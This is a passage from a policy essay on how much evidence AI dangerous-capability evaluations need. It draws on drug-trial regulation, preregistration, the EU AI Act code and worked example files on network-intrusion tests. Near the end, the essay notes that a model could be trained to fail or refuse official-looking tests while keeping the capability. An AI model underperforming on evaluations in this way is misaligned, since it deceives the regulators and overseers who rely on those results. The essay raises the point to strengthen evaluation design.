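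Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, address a wider problem. STREAM applies to one report at a time, while their system combines published information about models, benchmarks and test runs from many sources. It warns readers when a result lacks the settings needed to repeat it, or when two organisations report different scores. They applied it to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and measured how much was missing:

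| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Results lacking at least one basic setting needed for a rerun | 96.5% |
| Basic settings reported by developers, where outsiders also tested the model | 0.0% |
| The same settings reported by the outsiders | 16.6% |
| Median completeness of a benchmark's documentation | 10.7% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |
| Benchmarks with a link to a preregistration | 0.0% |

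The last figure may understate how often evaluators preregister. The system collects most of its information automatically from existing sources, which may have no place for a preregistration link, and Reuel and colleagues leave commitments made before a test to separate registration systems. Most of the benchmarks are also unrelated to dangerous capabilities. The missing settings are better evidence of a problem, because nobody can repeat the test properly without them.

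In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues found that recent system cards from leading developers give very little information about whether the developer ran benchmarks it did not report. Under their protocol, evaluators register a plan after the design stage and document every departure from it. Evaluators can still revise the plan, but readers will be able to see that they did.

### A confidential plan with a fixed date

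A public plan for a biological evaluation could help an attacker, for instance by revealing which step in making a pathogen the experts consider hardest. STREAM lets developers leave out such details if they give them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and include a statement from it in the report. An institute such as AISI or CAISI could also hold the plan before testing starts:

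1. The developer sends the institute the full plan, and the institute records the date.
2. The developer publishes the harmless parts, which would usually include the sample size, the error limits and the rules for exclusions.
3. After the test, the institute compares the plan with the full results and publishes a list of departures, without the hazardous details.

The developer can also publish a short code, called a *hash*, that a computer calculates from the file containing the full plan. Changing a single character of the plan produces a different code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the text. If the hidden details are easy to guess, the developer should add a long random string to the file, or outsiders could test their guesses against the code. According to *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding proposal for a system of this kind, almost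 nobody uses one yet.

A hash alone doesn't stop a developer from writing 20 plans, publishing a hash of each, and later revealing only the one that fits the results. The institute can prevent this by accepting only one plan for each claim, or by publishing how many it received. The institute would need enough staff to read the plans, and if it had helped run the tests, someone else should do the comparison.

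Developers will sometimes have good reasons to change a plan, such as a test network that stops working. They should then send the institute the new version, the reason for the change, and a statement of who had already seen any results. The institute would keep both versions so that it could tell whether the developer amended the plan before or after the results came in.

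## Writing a harmonised standard of sufficient evidence

A drug company can follow every recommendation in E9 and still not know whether its evidence is enough for approval. ICH harmonised how companies produce evidence, including how they state a hypothesis, choose an endpoint and limit errors. Each regulator decides, under its own laws, how much evidence it requires before a drug goes on sale.

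AI evaluators have no settled answer to either question. Governments have begun to address the first, how to run an evaluation, but mostly not the second.

### How many trials are enough

American law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works. FDA long took this to mean two successful trials. Since 1997 it has had the authority to accept one trial with other support, and it has usually done so for cancer drugs. In February, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that FDA would normally expect one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", which can be almost any supporting evidence, such as animal studies or results from similar drugs. Makary was then FDA's commissioner, and Prasad ran its centre for biological products. The new default halved the number of trials a typical applicant needed, without any change to E9.

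The argument for requiring two trials is that a useless drug is unlikely to pass both by chance. At the usual one-sided 2.5% level, 250 out of 10,000 useless drugs would pass one trial and about 6 would pass two. Prasad and Makary reply that companies now usually know how a drug is supposed to work and can measure whether it reaches its target, so fewer useless drugs get as far as a large trial.

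The strength of that reply depends on how many of the drugs in large trials work. The table assumes that each trial has 90% power and that FDA has no other evidence.

| Share of tested drugs that work | Useless drugs among those that pass one trial | Useless drugs among those that pass two |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.08% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |

If half of the drugs tested work, a second trial removes a fairly small risk and costs $30 million to $150 million, by Prasad and Makary's estimate. If only one in ten works, requiring just one trial leads to the approval of one useless drug for every four good ones.

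FDA published revised draft guidance in June. According to a law firm's summary, Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), FDA may accept a p-value above the usual one-sided 0.025 when earlier evidence makes it likely that the drug works. If the drug seemed unlikely to work before the trial, a p-value just below 0.025 may not be enough.

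The draft also requires the confirmatory evidence to be strong enough to replace the missing trial. If that trial had 90% power and a 2.5% false-positive rate, it would be 36 times as likely to succeed for a drug that works as for one that doesn't (0.9 ÷ 0.025). It would be hard to show that an animal study, or a theory about the drug's mechanism, distinguishes effective drugs from ineffective ones that well.

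Prasad and Makary expected critics to accuse FDA of lowering its standards. They answer that FDA approved unsafe and ineffective drugs even when it asked for two trials, and that no number of trials makes up for a poor comparison group or an analysis plan written afterwards. They are right about badly designed trials, but requiring only one trial doesn't improve its design. They also expect reviewers to examine a single trial more closely. Reviewers may do so, but a second team working with different patients can expose mistakes that no reviewer would find on paper.

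The firm Arnold & Porter has more practical concerns and suggests that companies ask FDA for examples of when one trial is persuasive enough and when a weaker p-value is acceptable. The comment period ended on 22 September.

The FDA may still require a second trial if a drug's mechanism is vague, if the endpoint is a surrogate, or if the first trial had a flaw. By those criteria, dangerous-capability evaluations would be poor candidates for relying on a single study, because nearly all of their endpoints are surrogates and nobody can explain mechanistically why a model failed a task.

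### What the evaluation institutes have agreed

AI's closest equivalent to ICH is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the ten-member group whose advice on elicitation came up earlier. In February 2026 it published a first list of agreed points, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Its members agreed that evaluators should decide what they are evaluating for before they begin, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, include estimates of uncertainty, and write headline findings that non-specialists can follow.

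The members left open whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm. Some evaluations, such as a comparison of two chatbots on general knowledge, don't need one. But nobody can justify a threshold for danger without a risk model, so the members would have to settle this question before they could agree on how much evidence is enough.

The July document, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is more detailed. Its main statistical recommendations are these:

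- Evaluators state their objectives, and define what they are measuring, before they run anything.
- They use a power analysis "where possible" to choose the number of test items.
- They run each item several times and report standard errors or intervals.
- They choose a summary that fits the purpose, such as a worst case for assessing risk.
- They check automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample.

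The recommendation to report uncertainty appears in a list of debugging tips. Preregistration appears only in the glossary, where the network calls it best practice and describes it as approving the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before testers get access to the model. A reader who followed the instructions but skipped the glossary would fix little in advance beyond the objectives.

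The network excluded the interpretation of results from the document's scope. It also excluded agent evaluations, human uplift studies, red-teaming and expert assessments, though it notes that many of the practices apply to agents too. Most of the decisions that matter rely on these tests. Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.2 and new weapons relied on exercises with human participants, and AISI's results on Zero Energy came from agents, so the document formally covers neither.

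Some of this may change. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's members will turn to agents next. The same announcement links to advice from the French institute INESIA, which recommends that evaluators with little money first work out who will use the result, for which decision, and what result would change the next step. A standard of sufficient evidence would have to start with the same questions. For now, this is one member's advice on setting priorities, and the network hasn't adopted it.

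The network built its document partly on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the American institute CAISI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three parts: choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The network's document covers the first two in detail but has no separate part for the third. NIST AI 800-2 is voluntary and covers only automated benchmarks. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The network's July document still lists it as an initial public draft.

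The network also has much less authority than ICH. The UK's AISI has no regulation to enforce, and CAISI works on voluntary standards. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American side calls the February consensus preliminary and promises to keep advocating for US interests. Drug regulators also had national interests when they agreed on E9, but they had applications to decide on and companies that wanted to file the same trial in three regions.

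### The European Union's rules

The European Union has gone furthest towards a rule with legal force. Companies can comply with its AI Act by following the voluntary code of practice mentioned earlier. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code requires evaluations to have "high scientific and technical rigour". This means that the results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting, are a fair guide to behaviour outside it, and can be reproduced by other people.

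The Code's glossary lists "large enough sample sizes" and measures of statistical significance and power as examples of how a company may show that its results are accurate, but it doesn't give a minimum sample size. The Code does give numbers for testers, who should usually get at least 20 business days and for whom three years of relevant work is one way to qualify. A company that tests its agent only ten times over 20 business days would meet the guideline on time, and the Code sets no minimum number of attempts that would rule this out.

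The Code's main shortcut is vague in the same way. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Among other things, the new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the old one's, "within a negligible margin of error". If two models each answer 200 questions and get about half of them right, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between their scores is about ±10 percentage points, which is too wide to call negligible. Narrowing it to ±1 point would take about 19,000 questions per model if the two sets of answers are independent, and usually fewer if both models answer the same questions. The Code asks for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for such errors, but again gives no number.

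The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Having the documents doesn't tell the Office whether the evidence in them is sufficient. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that companies still decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without telling companies how to choose. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from October,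 finds that companies' biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and formats differ. It recommends a standard format for reporting uplift and a named response for each capability threshold.

A taxonomy would be a good start, because everyone could see if one company stopped after 10 attempts and another after 300. The first company might then have to explain itself, but the Office would still have no agreed reason to reject 10 attempts as too few.

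### Draft contents of a standard

A standard could fill that gap without prescribing every detail. Some items need the same value everywhere so that files can be compared. For others, the right choice depends on the model or the threat, so the company should choose and give its reasons. Governments should decide how much risk to accept, because that is a political question.

| Item | What the evidence file contains | Fix, justify or leave to governments |
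|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence with the model version, the capability and the decision that depends on it | Fix the form |
| Estimand | Tasks, tools and safeguards covered; average or worst case; rules for refusals, crashes and exploits | Justify, but never count refusals as failures in a claim about misuse |
| Endpoint | One primary endpoint, with evidence that links it to real harm | Justify |
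| Threshold | A number and the threat model behind it | Leave to governments |
| Error rates | Chance of a false clearance; power; corrections for repeated attempts, several tests and early looks | Fix a 5% ceiling on false clearances; justify the rest |
| Elicitation | The attacker that testers tried to match, the budget, a log of what they tried, and room for later improvement | Justify |
| Positive control | A result showing that the test could have detected the capability | Fix the requirement; justify the control |
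| Prespecification | A dated plan, held by an outside body before the final test | Fix |
| Reporting | Counts of every kind of outcome, an interval, all runs, all departures from the plan | Fix |
| Second test | Results from another team | Leave to governments |
| Expiry and retesting | A date and a list of events that end the claim | Fix the events; justify the date |

The 5% ceiling is the easiest of these to criticise, because FDA itself now says that one significance level doesn't suit every drug, and a false clearance in biology could do far more damage than one in network intrusion. A government that wants 1% should be able to ask for it. The ceiling ensures that no government has to accept a file with a 20% chance of error because another did. Companies should also publish the chance of passing the test at several true success rates, so that a stricter regulator can check it against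 its own limit.

Letting each government set its own threshold works less well for AI than for drugs. Few people in Brazil will take a bad drug that Canada approves, but someone can use a dangerous agent released in Canada to attack a network in Brazil the same day. For capabilities that could cause harm across borders, governments would do better to agree on a minimum threshold and let each country be stricter.

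For elicitation, a standard could describe a few default attackers, and companies could argue for others. The EU's code already describes one, though for the purpose of protecting models from theft. That attacker is a group of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and their own infrastructure. Testers could try to match the group by giving the agent tools and prompts as good as those ten people could build. They wouldn't have to outspend it many times over in repeated attempts, which the earlier arithmetic showed to be impractical.

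The last row has no close equivalent in E9, because tablets don't get stronger when computation gets cheaper. Suppose evaluators tested an agent with *B* tokens per attempt, attackers can currently afford *A*, and the price of tokens halves every *h* months. The attackers will reach the tested budget after

*h* × log₂(*B*/*A*) months

If the test used 100 million tokens, attackers can afford 25 million, and prices halve every six months, the evidence stays valid for a year. A test that used only as many tokens as attackers can afford today is out of date almost at once. The claim should also expire early if the company changes the model, if someone publishes a tool that clearly improves the agent's scores, or if the agent takes part in a real attack of a kind ruled out in the file. The EU's code has a limited version of this rule. If an older model no longer counts as a safe reference, companies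 that relied on the comparison have six months to find another reference or do the full assessment.

### One file that suffices and one that doesn't

Suppose the company from the earlier example, which wants to release an agent, claims that it is not much use for breaking into small company networks. The regulator expects monitoring to stop an attacker after two attempts, and will accept a 20% chance that at least one attempt succeeds. The highest acceptable success rate per attempt is then 1 − √0.8, or about 10%, by the earlier formula.

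Here are two files that the company could submit.

| | File 1 | File 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Final test | 124 networks, one attempt at each | 20 networks, 50 attempts at each |
| Successes | 1 | 0 |
| Upper 95% limit as reported | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Refusals | None, because testers used a version that doesn't refuse | All 300 attempts at six of the networks, counted as failures |
| Budget per attempt | 100 million tokens | 2 million tokens |
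| Elicitation log | The last ten changes to the prompt made no difference on separate tuning networks | None |
| Positive control | The agent solved 9 of 10 easy networks that it normally solves; a stronger agent broke into 70 of the 124 | None |
| Plan | Held by a government institute before the final test | Written afterwards |
| Expiry | 12 months, or earlier if the model or tools change | None |

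File 2 looks better at first. It has eight times as many attempts, no successes, and an upper limit more than ten times lower.

Only File 1 provides sufficient evidence. The company planned to rule out a success rate of 5%, half the regulator's threshold, so that later tools could double the rate without making the claim false. To pass, the agent could succeed at most twice in 124 attempts. An agent with a true rate of 5% had just under a 5% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 1% had an 87% chance. Three successes would have meant failure, even though 3 of 124 is only 2.4%, because the upper limit on the true rate would then have been about 6%.

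The agent's one success may have been luck, or the agent may have a trick that works every time on that kind of network. The testers can't tell which from one attempt, so they should read the log, have the agent attack the same network several more times and report what they find as exploratory. If the agent gets in every time, the regulator may want to warn the people who run such networks, even though the average is still below the threshold.

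File 2's upper limit of 0.3% depends on treating 1,000 attempts as independent. The agent never tried to break into six of the networks, so the file contains evidence on only 14. If the correlation between attempts at the same network is 0.5, the 700 remaining attempts are equivalent to about 27 independent ones, and the upper limit is roughly 10%. That is barely below the threshold, even before accounting for the small token budget. No model finished AISI's simulated company network with fewer than 30 million tokens, so one would expect both a harmless agent and a dangerous one to fail repeatedly at 2 million. Without a positive control, the regulator also can't be sure that the test software worked.

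More attempts of the same kind wouldn't make the evidence in File 2 sufficient. The company would have to find more networks, get a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and spend more on each attempt. AISI estimated that an attempt with 100 million tokens costs $85. At that price per token, the attempts would cost at most about $10,500 in File 1 and $1,700 in File 2. Building 124 networks probably costs more, and several companies could share that expense if an institute kept the networks private.

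Another regulator could reasonably refuse File 1. Suppose that regulator uses the stricter threshold of 0.35% from the earlier example with 30 attempts, about a tenth of File 1's upper limit. The regulator can see from the file alone that the evidence falls short, just as a drug regulator can accept that a trial followed E9 and still want another trial. This threshold calls for about 850 networks, which nobody is likely to build, so the company would do better to test for an easier skill that every such attack requires, or to keep its safeguards on.

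### Objections to a standard

Many evaluators think their methods are too new to standardise. Tests also differ widely between uses, which is the starting point of NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft released for comment in August. If governments had fixed a method in 2023, they might well have chosen a multiple-choice test, and companies might still be running it.

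The draft table avoids most of this by requiring very few specific methods. A company could fill in every row using a frequentist or a Bayesian test, whether it was testing an agent or running a trial with volunteers. ICH's E9 has lasted since 1998 partly because it doesn't prescribe particular tests.

ICH also has a procedure for revising its guidelines. Experts agree on a draft, regulators publish it for comment, ICH adopts a final text, and its members put it into practice. ICH added estimands to E9 in an addendum and has updated its advice on heart rhythm through questions and answers, without rewriting either guideline in full. Regulators can also withdraw a rule that has served its purpose, as FDA did with its limits for diabetes drugs.

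But that procedure is slow. Twenty-one years passed between E9 and the addendum, and ICH still hadn't adopted the draft on adaptive designs a year after endorsing it. AI models took at most eight months to go from first finishing AISI's weakly defended company network to solving Zero Energy. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, such as every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. Two years between reviews may be fine for the rule that a company must deposit its plan, but it is far too long for a token budget.

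The standard should keep the two apart. The main text would contain the rows of the table and change rarely. An annex would list default attackers, token budgets and tests that models have saturated, and a small technical group could revise it every few months. The EU's chairs led the drafting of an entire chapter in nine months, so a few pages of numbers shouldn't take long. But quick revisions leave outsiders less time to object, and companies with large policy teams will be better placed to follow them. The group should therefore publish its reasons for each change, and anyone should be able to challenge them at the next full review.

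Companies may also train their models to do well on the official test. In most of AI, this means that a model has seen the answers and scores too high. For a rule-out claim, the danger is a score that is too low, because a company could train its model to fail or refuse tasks that look like the official ones while it keeps the same skill elsewhere. Keeping the test tasks secret helps in both cases. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, though it begins with models that handle images and text, not with dangerous capabilities.

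Keeping tasks secret makes mistakes in them harder to find, since outsiders can't point out a broken task they have never seen. An institute could publish each batch of tasks after retiring it, leaving out anything hazardous. The draft table requires a company to say how many new tasks it used and where they came from, so it doesn't depend on a fixed set.

Small evaluators may object to the cost, and the network hasn't decided whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. They can if the evaluator makes a correspondingly weaker claim. An evaluator that can afford only 29 attempts on different networks can still rule out a 10% success rate at a stated budget if every attempt fails, but it can't leave any room for later improvement.

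The objection about false assurance is harder to answer. A company could satisfy every row and still be wrong because the threat model missed the attack that eventually happens. In the earlier example of a poor surrogate, a dangerous model had a 22% chance of passing although the statistical error rate was 5%. Once an official standard exists, people may stop asking about that 17-percentage-point difference. Companies may also stop testing once they meet the minimum.

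Prasad and Makary make a similar point about drugs, warning that two trials can falsely reassure people who never check the quality of either. Part of their remedy is to collect better data on drugs after approval, and GovAI recommends monitoring models for biological misuse after release. This is a weaker safeguard for AI. A drug's side effects usually appear one patient at a time, so regulators can act after the first few dozen cases, but an agent's ability to help make a pandemic virus might go unnoticed until a pandemic has begun.

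Still, companies already assure the public that their models are below dangerous thresholds, often without saying what result would have changed their minds. A standard would at least give outsiders something definite to check. Regulators can also reduce the risk of misunderstanding by never shortening the verdict to "safe". For File 1, the verdict would be that this version of the agent breaks into fewer than 5% of small company networks per attempt, with up to 100 million tokens and the tools the testers used. It would also state that the finding expires in 12 months.
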